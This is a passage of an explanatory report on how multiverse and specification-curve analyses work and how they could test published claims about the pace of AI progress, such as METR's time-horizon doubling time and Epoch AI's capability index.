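# Specification-curve and multiverse analysis of AI progress trends

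## AI trend claims and the choices behind them

Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis both test how much a statistical result depends on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis with every defensible combination of those choices, or a sample of them, and reports all the results. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, above a chart showing which choices produced each one. Social scientists developed both methods in the 2010s. This report applies them to published estimates of how fast AI is improving, which rest on little data and many choices. METR, Epoch AI and independent statisticians have varied some of these choices and published the results, but as of 6 December 2026 nobody appears to have published a full specification curve of an AI capability trend.

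### Four headline claims

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

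Using scores up to December 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. It dated this 90% acceleration to April 2024.

METR published two further claims in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that a basic measure of OpenAI's AI models had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times.

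Each of these four numbers describes a different quantity, so they do not conflict. But readers tend to treat them all as answers to "how fast is AI progressing?", which is why the quantities need some explanation.

### What the measures are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers or outside testers give the same tasks to many AI models and compare the scores. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over long periods, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. METR and Epoch AI each developed a method to work around this problem.

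METR measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose estimated horizon of 4 minutes means that it succeeds about half the time on a software task that takes a person 4 minutes. Because the horizon measures human time, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

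The ECI instead combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model, using statistical methods that estimate benchmark difficulty and model ability together. It is a broader measure than the time horizon, but its points can't be converted into everyday units such as minutes, dollars or tasks. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the 20-point difference has no equivalent in those units.

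The seven-times claim is about pretraining loss, which does not involve tasks. An AI language model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the figure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches AI models to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

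To read a trend off any of these measures, an analyst plots each AI model as a point, with release date along the bottom and score up the side, and fits a line. For the ECI the slope comes out in points per year. Time horizons cover too wide a range for an ordinary scale: GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, one of 110 minutes, more than 3,000 times as long. The analyst therefore plots the logarithm of the horizon *h* against time *t* in years:

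log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt*

On this scale, exponential growth looks like a straight line. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per year, and 1/*b* is the doubling time in years. The exact doubling time reported as "seven months" is 207 days, so *b* is about 1.76 and horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

A claim of acceleration also requires a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted line may change slope. The headline figure is the ratio of the slope after that date to the slope before it. In the fit by Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, which gives the figure of "seven times".

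### Where the two series stand

Updates to METR's time-horizon plot paused for half a year in 2026. On 8 May, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the plot as having ended with that update.

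It resumed on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Both news reports say METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven. Four months is closer to the estimate from newer AI models alone, and the two figures are easy to confuse when a doubling time is quoted without the period it covers.

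Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's ECI table in December 2025 with 154 points, and AI models released in 2026 have passed it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers were using the index in early December 2026 to check the pretraining claim, and neither the ECI nor METR's own new capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

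### From test results to a doubling time

The seven-month claim is the best documented of the four, so it is a good one to examine closely. METR started with a large table of attempts by people and AI models at software tasks.

The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning problems that take 8 hours each. A computer can score all of them automatically, which isn't true of much real work. When the researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 AI models on the 170 tasks.

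METR then paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and set each task's length to the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. The measured lengths depend on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code.

Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, and METR then scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks yield a graded score, so METR had to set a pass mark for them, which it based on human performance. It also gave less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that no family would dominate the results.

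METR fitted a curve to each AI model's successes and failures, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Choosing 80% instead makes the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which goes from 207 days to 204.

Analysts also have to choose which AI models to plot. The paper covers 12 that were at the frontier when released and 4 that were close to it. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. Later revisions selected models differently. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had horizon estimates, leaving out some because they were no longer available and others because they had been far from the frontier.

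The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Data from 2019 onward give a doubling time of 207 days, while the AI models of 2024 alone give the 143 days already mentioned, almost a third less. The last choice is the type of curve, and METR chose exponential growth, a straight line through the logarithms, after finding that it fit the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

That makes seven decisions, some of which contain several smaller ones. Just six decisions with three defensible options each would give 3⁶ = 729 possible analyses of the same table. Many would agree closely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. So a decision can change one output a lot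 and another very little, and it is hard to tell which without testing it.

Kwa and colleagues report a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which they obtained by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks and attempts were included, with the main decisions held fixed. Both 143 and 70 days fall outside it. This doesn't make 207 wrong, because the average pace since 2019 and the pace in 2024 are different estimands (the exact quantities an analysis is meant to estimate). A reader who wants to know about next year may care more about the 2024 pace.

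### Forking paths

Psychologists call this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used the term for the open decisions in a study, such as how much data to collect, which measures to report and which cases to drop. They simulated studies with no real effect. A single test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time. When a researcher could use four common kinds of flexibility and report whichever version gave a significant result, the rate rose to about 61%.

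The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that the choice of analysis can mislead even researchers who don't try many analyses and publish the best. A researcher may run only one analysis and still be misled if different data would have led to a different analysis. The usual error calculations assume that the procedure was fixed in advance, so they understate the chance of error when the data helped to pick the procedure.

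Suppose an analyst looks at a plot of AI scores and notices that the points bend upwards in 2024. She fits a line with a breakpoint there and finds a significant change of slope. She has run only one test, but she would have put the breakpoint in 2023 if the points had bent then, and she would have fitted a single line and reported steady growth if they hadn't bent at all. Her test needs to account for all the places where she could have noticed a bend.

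All of this can happen in good faith. The analyst makes a sensible decision at each step, and statistics courses teach students to look at the data before modelling it. Gelman and Loken disliked terms such as "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest a conscious hunt for significance. METR publishes its analysis code and data for the time horizons, and it presented the possible speed-up since 2024 as tentative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) disclaimed any criticism of METR's conduct while redrawing its chart of Anthropic's AI models in several ways, for example without trend lines or with public AI models only. The charts leave readers with different impressions. One version had a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and it matched the points quite well.

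### Why AI trends are especially exposed

Including or excluding a single AI model can change the conclusion, mainly because these trends rest on so few data points. The seven-month trend line is fitted to about a dozen models, and OpenAI's loss series has 13 points. METR's early suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 rested on only six, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased OpenAI model out of their fit, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the acceleration, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll.

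Grouping the data points differently can change a trend as much as dropping one. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still running in November 2026, splits the ECI record by laboratory. The 2024 acceleration then looks like an acceleration at OpenAI, which held the frontier at the time, while Anthropic's came only in late 2025. On that reading, "the frontier sped up in 2024" is true but a poor description of the industry as a whole. The choice of measure also matters. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show a speed-up, but the fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, shows none.

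Analysts also know the data before they start. A laboratory researcher can write down the analysis before collecting any data, but scores for AI models are published one release at a time, and anyone qualified to fit a trend to them has probably already seen the plot and heard other people's theories about it. Only future models can supply data that nobody has seen, and they come out slowly.

Nguyen and Fithian connect the time-horizon plot with expectations of investment returns and with campaigns to slow AI down, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. People on either side have a number they would like to see. The press also simplifies the trend. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" every seven months, although it is the length of the tasks that doubles.

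Outsiders cannot check how some claims would change under different analysis choices. The time-horizon data are public, and several people have reanalysed them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, and METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

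## How a multiverse analysis and a specification curve are made

Sceptics of METR's seven-month doubling time can refit the trend with different choices, but this rarely settles the argument because they had to choose an analysis too. In a multiverse analysis, nobody has to choose a single analysis. The method comes from psychology, and its early examples concern menstrual cycles and hurricane names.

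### One survey, 120 datasets

Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reanalysed two surveys by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had asked whether women's religiosity and politics vary with the menstrual cycle. The surveys covered 275 and 502 women. In both, single women reported less religiosity if they were at a fertile point in the cycle, and women in relationships reported more. The p-values were 0.012 and 0.004. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

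The questionnaires did not directly record who was fertile or who was single. Durante and colleagues had to work both out from the answers, which took five decisions:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile and which as infertile (five options)
- how to estimate the start of a woman's next period, from which her cycle day follows (two options in the first survey, three in the second)
- whether a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single, as in a relationship, or not at all (three options)
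- whether to drop women with irregular cycles, and by which measure of cycle length (three options)
- whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Steegen and colleagues took the options from published papers by Durante and her collaborators where they could, so that the original researchers would find the choices hard to dismiss. Durante's group had used five different definitions of fertile days in five papers.

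For the first survey, the options multiply to 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of these are inconsistent, for instance because they use a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but her computed cycle length to place her in the cycle. Removing those 60 leaves 120 datasets, all built from the same answers. The second survey yields 210 datasets.

The team then ran the original test on every dataset. In the first survey, only 7 of the 120 datasets (6%) gave a significant result for religiosity, and the other p-values were spread fairly evenly up to 1. If there were no effect, 5% of results would be significant on average. The published p-value of 0.012 was correct for its dataset, but almost any other way of preparing the data would have given a non-significant result. The second survey was less clear-cut. Of its 210 datasets, 88 (42%) gave a significant result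 for religiosity, and about half did for social attitudes, voting preference and campaign donations.

To show which choices led to significant results, Steegen and colleagues laid out the p-values in a grid with one cell per combination of choices. For religiosity in the second survey, the results depended heavily on how women who were dating were classified. If they counted as being in a relationship, most results were not significant. If they counted as single or were left out, the result depended on the definition of fertile days. Two definitions nearly always gave a significant result and a third rarely did.

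Future researchers can use this to see what to fix. A less ambiguous question about relationships would have removed one decision and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 datasets. Preregistration, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, stops the data from influencing which combination of choices they make, but readers still see the result of only that combination.

Steegen and colleagues varied only how the data were prepared and kept the statistical test the same. They noted that analysts could also combine different choices about the data with different choices about the statistical analysis. An analysis of an AI trend needs to vary both, because selecting the AI models is a choice about the data and selecting the shape of the trend line is a choice about the statistical analysis.

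### From a list of choices to a curve

The psychologists Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had written about researcher degrees of freedom in 2011, independently developed a similar method. In *Specification Curve* (2015), they proposed listing the reasonable specifications, plotting the estimate from each, and testing the estimates jointly.

To list the specifications, the analyst writes down every decision between the hypothesis and the final number, along with the reasonable options for each, and forms all the combinations. A specification stays on the list if it is a fair test of the hypothesis, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. An analyst might reasonably take the logarithm of *x* + 1, but adding a version with *x* + 1.1 would count the same analysis twice. People will disagree about which options are reasonable, and that disagreement can matter more than any later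 step.

Their main example was a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The journal later published four critical letters that proposed other ways to analyse the data. Jung and colleagues had studied 92 Atlantic hurricanes. They decided to leave out Katrina and Audrey, the two deadliest, after running the analysis with both included.

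Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions: which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, what to control for, which type of regression to use, and whether to model a feminine name as adding deaths in every storm or mainly in the destructive ones. Combining the options for these decisions gave 1,728 specifications.

Nearly all of the specifications (1,704) estimated more deaths for feminine names, but only 37 of the estimates were significant. The median estimate was 1.63 extra deaths, and the range was about −1 to +12. The critics had argued about particular choices, such as whether to control for the damage a storm caused. The curve made much of that argument unnecessary, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant.

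The other example was a field experiment on job discrimination by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They sent employers fictitious résumés, some with distinctively Black names, and concluded that Black applicants got fewer callbacks and gained less from a better résumé. Simonsohn and colleagues crossed three samples (men, women or both), fifteen measures of résumé quality and two types of regression, which makes 90 specifications for each of the two conclusions.

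### Reading the two panels

A specification curve has an upper and a lower panel that share a horizontal axis. Each position on that axis is one specification. In the upper panel, a dot shows each specification's estimate, often with a confidence interval, and the estimates increase from left to right. The lower panel has a row for each option, and a mark in a row means that the specification at that position used that option.

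The upper panel always rises from left to right because the analyst sorts the estimates from smallest to largest. The horizontal axis shows their rank, not time, though a curve of AI trend estimates could easily be mistaken for a chart of AI progress. The important features are how far the curve rises, whether it crosses zero or another value of interest, and whether it climbs smoothly or in steps.

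For example, HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a teaching note from Harvard Business School, uses data on 1978 cars to estimate how much more foreign cars cost than domestic ones. The analysis can include or omit each of four controls (fuel economy, trunk space, weight and length), and it can control for headroom in two different ways or not at all. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 specifications. The estimates range from $312 to $3,711.

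Whether a specification includes weight explains most of that range. The 24 lowest estimates all come from specifications that leave weight out and the 24 highest from those that include it, so the weight row in the lower panel is empty on the left and full on the right. There is a smaller step within the upper half, where the eight lowest estimates, between about $3,070 and $3,180, all treat headroom as a set of categories, and the next estimate is above $3,500. The marks for trunk space are scattered along the whole row, so that choice seems to matter little overall.

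The hurricane plot can be read the same way. A negative estimate requires an unusual combination of choices, including leaving out the year, using the logarithm of damage and running an ordinary linear regression. All 1,728 specifications wouldn't fit on the plot, so Simonsohn and colleagues showed the 50 highest estimates, the 50 lowest and a random 200 of the rest.

A specification curve doesn't show whether all its dots estimate the same quantity. The price gap between foreign and domestic cars is a different estimand from the price gap between foreign and domestic cars *of equal weight*. The big step in the car curve is partly due to this change in estimand.

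### The joint test

The number of significant results in a specification curve is hard to interpret. Thirteen of the 90 specifications gave a significant result for the claim that Black applicants gain less from better résumés. That is 14%, well over the 5% expected by chance. But the specifications all use the same résumés and largely the same variables, so a chance pattern in the data that makes one of them significant will probably make similar specifications significant too, and a single such pattern could account for all thirteen results.

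The joint test deals with this by finding out what whole curves look like when there is no effect. For the hurricanes it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the names among the storms. Deaths, damage and dates stay as they were, but any link between a storm's name and its deaths is now accidental.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and record a summary of the curve, such as the median estimate or the number of significant results.
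3. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 864,000 analyses in total.
4. Count how many of the 500 summaries are at least as extreme as the real one.

Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 produced at least 37 significant results. The joint p-value is therefore 425/500 = 0.85, so the real hurricane data look like data in which names make no difference.

| Finding | Specifications | Median estimate | Significant, in the predicted direction | Joint p (median) | Joint p (number significant) | Verdict |
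|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine-named hurricanes kill more people | 1,728 | 1.63 more deaths | 37 | 0.459 | 0.850 | Not robust |
| Black applicants get fewer callbacks | 90 | 3.1 percentage points fewer | 85 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 | Robust |
| Black applicants gain less from a better résumé | 90 | 2.0 percentage points less | 13 | 0.030 | 0.162 | Weak |

The 2015 version also tested how many specifications agreed on the direction of the effect. For callbacks, all 90 agreed, but the p-value was still 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues counted ties as half, so about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have been unanimous. Specifications that share most of their data tend to agree even when there is no effect. The 2020 journal version replaced this statistic with an average of the specifications' z-values (each estimate's distance from zero in standard errors).

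Shuffling is legitimate for the hurricanes because any storm could have received any name. It wouldn't be for AI models, since nobody assigned their release dates at random. For data like these, specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the guide to a free package for the statistics language R, describes a version that removes the effect by subtraction. If specification *k* relates an outcome *y* to a variable *x* and estimates an effect *b*, the analyst replaces the outcome with

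*y*\*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

so that the estimated effect becomes exactly zero. The analyst then draws rows of data at random with replacement (a bootstrap), reruns every specification on the same drawn rows, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Using the same rows for all specifications preserves the dependence between them.

The guide's worked example has 24 specifications. With the effect removed, 95% of the resampled curves had between 0 and 10 significant positive results, so even 10 significant results out of 24 would not be evidence of an effect. In the example's real data, all 24 were significant, and no resampled curve came close to that.

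The test also tolerates some bad specifications, as Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson showed in *Specification curve analysis*, the journal version. They simulated data with no effect and analysed them with a type of regression whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression on its own gave a false positive more than 40% of the time. The joint test on the same regressions gave one about 5% of the time, as intended, because the resampled curves contained the same flaw as the real one. This protects only against false positives and doesn't make a biased estimate of an effect's size more accurate.

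For an AI trend, the analyst must choose which effect to remove. If *y* is the logarithm of the time horizon and *x* is the release date, subtracting *b*ₖ*x*ₖ leaves a flat line, and the analyst would be testing whether AI has made any progress since 2019, which nobody doubts. To test a claim of acceleration, the analyst would subtract only the *extra* slope after the breakpoint, leaving artificial data that grow at a steady pace. A time-horizon trend also has only about a dozen AI models to resample, compared with 1,000 rows in the guide's example, so some resamples would contain hardly any models from after the breakpoint.

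### How the number of specifications grows

The number of specifications is the product of the numbers of options for each choice, so *k* choices with *n* options each give *n*ᵏ specifications. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, gives an example with 3 ways to measure a variable, 2 ways to process the data, 3 types of fit and 2 ways to estimate it, which makes 36 specifications. Adding another choice with 3 options would make 108.

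Optional control variables increase the number of specifications the most, because each one can be included or left out, which doubles the total. *Introducing RobustiPy* (Valdenegro Ibarra, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ten of them give 1,024 specifications and twenty give more than a million. Analyses of AI trends seldom include control variables, but choosing benchmarks has the same effect. If an analyst can include or drop any of 20 benchmarks, there are also over a million combinations, most of them hard to justify.

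Simple fits take little computing time, even across many specifications. specr's example ran 24 specifications on 1,000 resamples, or 24,000 fits, in about two seconds. At that rate, the 729 specifications from six three-way choices would take about a minute with 1,000 resamples each. Re-estimating every AI model's horizon for each specification would take longer but require no new measurements. A specification that requires AI models to attempt new tasks could cost a lot of money, and some of the older models are no longer available.

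If the full set is too large, a random sample is usually enough. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a few thousand specifications. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *m* randomly drawn specifications is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). With *m* = 2,000, that is at most about 1.1 percentage points, so the sample gives the share of significant results to within roughly two points, however many specifications exist. The sample is also reliable for the middle of the curve, but less so for the ends, because it may miss an extreme result that needs a rare combination of options.

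### Finding the choices that matter

The lower panel gives a first impression of which choices change the result. A simple way to measure this is to group the estimates by option and compare the medians. In the car data, the median is about $3,550 for specifications that include weight and $2,040 for those that don't, a gap of about $1,500. For trunk space, the gap is less than $20.

Trunk space does matter in some specifications. Adding it raises the estimate from $312 to $1,190 when there are no other controls, but only from $3,637 to $3,686 when weight is included. It changes the estimate by more than $75 only in specifications that leave out both weight and length. Those are all at the low end of the curve, so even large changes among them hardly affect the median. The analyst should therefore look at pairs of choices as well as single ones. An analysis of variance can show how much of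 the spread each choice and each pair accounts for, using the finished multiverse as a dataset with one row per specification. Short and colleagues also suggest machine-learning methods such as random forests, which can detect more complicated interactions but are harder to interpret.

### Why changing one choice at a time can miss the problem

Most papers include robustness checks. The researchers start from their preferred analysis, change one decision, report that the result hardly changed, then change it back and try the next. With six decisions of three options each, this takes 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 of the 729 possible analyses. The other 716 differ from the preferred analysis in at least two decisions, so one-at-a-time checks do not test them.

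Here is an invented case in which two choices matter only together. A laboratory releases one AI model a year for seven years. Each model's time horizon is four times the previous year's, except that the sixth is twice as long as this pattern predicts. The seventh is back on the pattern. The analyst has to decide whether to start the trend with the first model or the fourth, and whether to leave out the newest model because its horizon is hard to measure. A straight line through the logarithms gives these doubling times:

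| | Trend starts with first AI model | Trend starts with fourth AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Newest AI model included | 5.8 months | 5.7 months |
| Newest AI model left out | 5.6 months | 4.8 months |

Relative to the top-left estimate, either change alone moves the doubling time by 0.2 months or less, so an analyst who checked them separately would call the estimate robust. Making both changes shortens the doubling time by a month. One high point has little effect on the slope of a long series, and in the short series the newest model lowers the end of the line. Without the longer series or the newest model, the high point is the last of only three points and makes the trend steeper.

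In the car data, for example, the specification that controls only for weight and length gives a price gap of $3,573. Dropping length gives $3,637 and dropping weight gives $2,801, both significant. Dropping both gives $312, with a 95% interval from −$1,192 to $1,816. Length and weight both measure the size of a car, so either can stand in for the other, and a check that drops one control at a time always leaves one of them in place.

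Some analysis choices overlap in AI trend data. For example, the choice of period partly determines which AI models are in the fit, and dropping the older models has much the same effect as starting later. Running every combination of options is the only sure way to find out which combinations matter.

### Guidance and software

Short and colleagues offer the most up-to-date instructions. They divide the work into defining the focus, defining the multiverse, computing it, plotting it and interpreting it. They recommend preregistering the list of specifications, since an analyst could otherwise quietly drop the inconvenient ones. They also advise measuring how similar the resulting datasets are. If two rules for excluding data remove nearly the same rows, the results will agree, but that agreement is little evidence of robustness.

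The package specr handles ordinary regressions in R, and RobustiPy does so in Python. Valdenegro Ibarra and colleagues built RobustiPy, which includes the joint test, bootstrapping and checks of how well each fit predicts unseen data. Most packages used to lack joint tests, and HBS RCS told researchers to program their own. Joint tests are still easy to get wrong. The joint-test function in an early development version of specr refitted each specification on too many rows, which made the p-values too small. The developers have asked anyone who used it to rerun the analysis.

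Packages for single regressions are poorly suited to analyzing AI trends, because an estimate such as METR's has several stages, including weighting tasks, fitting a curve for each AI model, and then fitting the trend. Tools such as Boba or the R package multiverse work better. The analyst marks the decision points in an ordinary script, and the software runs every valid combination of choices from start to finish.

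## Deciding which analyses to include, with a worked example

Software can run every combination of choices on an analyst's list, but the analyst has to decide which options belong on it. In *A Guide to the Multiverse*, the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that researchers often get this wrong, and that a multiverse full of poor options can hide a real effect.

Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3% of the multiverse, makes the better choice throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to one in 243, or 0.4%. The median of all the results then mostly reflects analyses that make at least one clearly worse choice.

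Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which they set the direct effect of inflammation on depression to 0.20 standard deviations. They ran all 1,216 combinations of 19 ways to measure inflammation from four biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The median estimate was 0.01. About a quarter of the estimates were significant, some positive and some negative. Anyone who didn't know how the data had been made would probably have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

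Much of the error came from one control variable, fatigue. In the invented data, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative link that cancels the real, positive one.

The two psychologists then reviewed each option and discarded about 99% of the combinations. They kept two good composite measures of inflammation and three outlier rules, which makes six specifications. Because a real researcher might not know whether fatigue is a result of depression or one of its causes, they ran the six twice, once without fatigue and once with it. The six estimates without fatigue were all significant and fell between 0.14 and 0.16. Those with fatigue fell between −0.04 and 0.01, and none was significant.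 The results couldn't show which set was right, but they showed that the conclusion depended on the role of fatigue and that the outlier rules hardly mattered.

### Three kinds of decision

On this account, two options are equivalent if they measure what is being studied about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. Published multiverses often include options that don't measure it equally well. One study of teenagers' well-being included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire (1 would mean no noise). Results from the short versions were bound to be weaker, so their disagreement with the full version was little evidence about robustness.

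Each decision in an analysis then falls into one of three types.

**Equivalent in principle.** The analyst has good reason to expect the same answer from every option, apart from noise. These decisions belong in a multiverse. One AI example is how to average the times of several people who completed the same task. METR uses the geometric mean. One of the main authors of its time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), estimates that the arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% longer. If every task gets longer by the same factor, so does every horizon, and

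log₂(1.25*h*) = log₂ *h* + 0.32

The whole trend line moves up by 0.32 and its slope stays the same. The two averages therefore give the same doubling time, at least if the 25% applies to short and long tasks alike. But they give different horizons for any particular AI model. One reason to prefer the geometric mean for estimating those horizons is that Kwa and colleagues found it better predicts how AI models perform.

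**Not equivalent.** Evidence or theory shows that one option is better, and the worse one should stay out. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it fitted each AI model's success curve. The fit included a penalty on steep curves, and this made all of them slightly too shallow. The horizons of weak AI models tended to come out too short and those of strong ones too long. Since the weak ones are mostly the older ones, the mistake would tend to make progress look faster than it was. An analyst could easily run the trend with and without the mistake and call it a robustness check, but nobody defends the uncorrected version, so it has no place in the multiverse. (It is still worth reporting how much the correction changed.)

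A choice is **uncertain** when its options probably differ but nobody knows which is better. One example is how to treat people who tried a task and failed. METR leaves them out when it sets the length of a task. Kwa and colleagues explain that many failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lacking the right expertise, or giving up early because the payment scheme rewarded moving on. But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Both arguments seem sound, and deciding between them would require a record of why each person failed.

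For uncertain decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running a separate multiverse for each option, as they did with fatigue, and then asking what further evidence would resolve the uncertainty. They advise against putting all the options into one curve, as one would for equivalent options. The median is a fair summary when the options are equivalent, because the spread between them is noise, but if one option is right and the other wrong, the median is a mixture of the two. For the failed attempts, the decision matters fairly little, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that they hardly affect the doubling time.

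Researchers could still use this to choose their results, by declaring the inconvenient options "not equivalent". Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to publish a reason for each classification, which others can criticize. I would put more weight on a rule they follow in their example. They doubted one of the four biomarkers because it barely correlated with the other three, without checking whether it predicted depression. For AI trends, researchers should likewise judge a set of tasks by how well people have timed them, and never by whether the resulting doubling time looks plausible.

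The framework is less helpful for choosing the shape of the trend line. Its authors say their three criteria leave gaps, including outliers and the choice of statistical fit.

### Record or typical release?

The analyst has to fix the estimand before doing any of this classifying. "How fast does the record improve?" and "how fast does a typical release improve?" are separate questions that can have different true answers, even though they sound similar and their code differs only in a filter on the list of AI models.

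Two releases from December 2024 show the difference. According to *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reprints METR's data, OpenAI's o1 came out on 5 December with a horizon of 41 minutes, and DeepSeek V3 followed on 26 December with 18.5 minutes. DeepSeek V3 has no effect on the record, but in a fit to all releases it is a low point near the end of the series, which flattens the trend. An analyst should leave it out when estimating when AI will first be able to do a certain kind of work, but keep it in when estimating what the average new model can do.

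If an analyst puts both versions into one specification curve, part of the spread will come from the difference between the questions. A reader would take that spread as a sign of fragility, when it could equally be a finding, such as the leaders pulling away from everyone else. The median of such a curve also doesn't provide an answer to either question. The two questions belong in separate multiverses, each with its own choices about tasks, dates and curves.

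The data also limit which of these questions we can answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a record as a horizon higher than any previous one. But METR warns that its list doesn't include all of the most capable AI models, and names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a published horizon. So a "record" here is the highest horizon to date among the AI models METR has measured. Typical releases are even harder to study, because METR mostly tests notable ones.

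### Eight analyses of six AI models

A small example shows how much the choice of analyses can matter. Kwa and colleagues measured six AI models on their own 170 tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source software projects. They published the models' time horizons on both sets, but only one doubling time for SWE-bench Verified, about 70 days.

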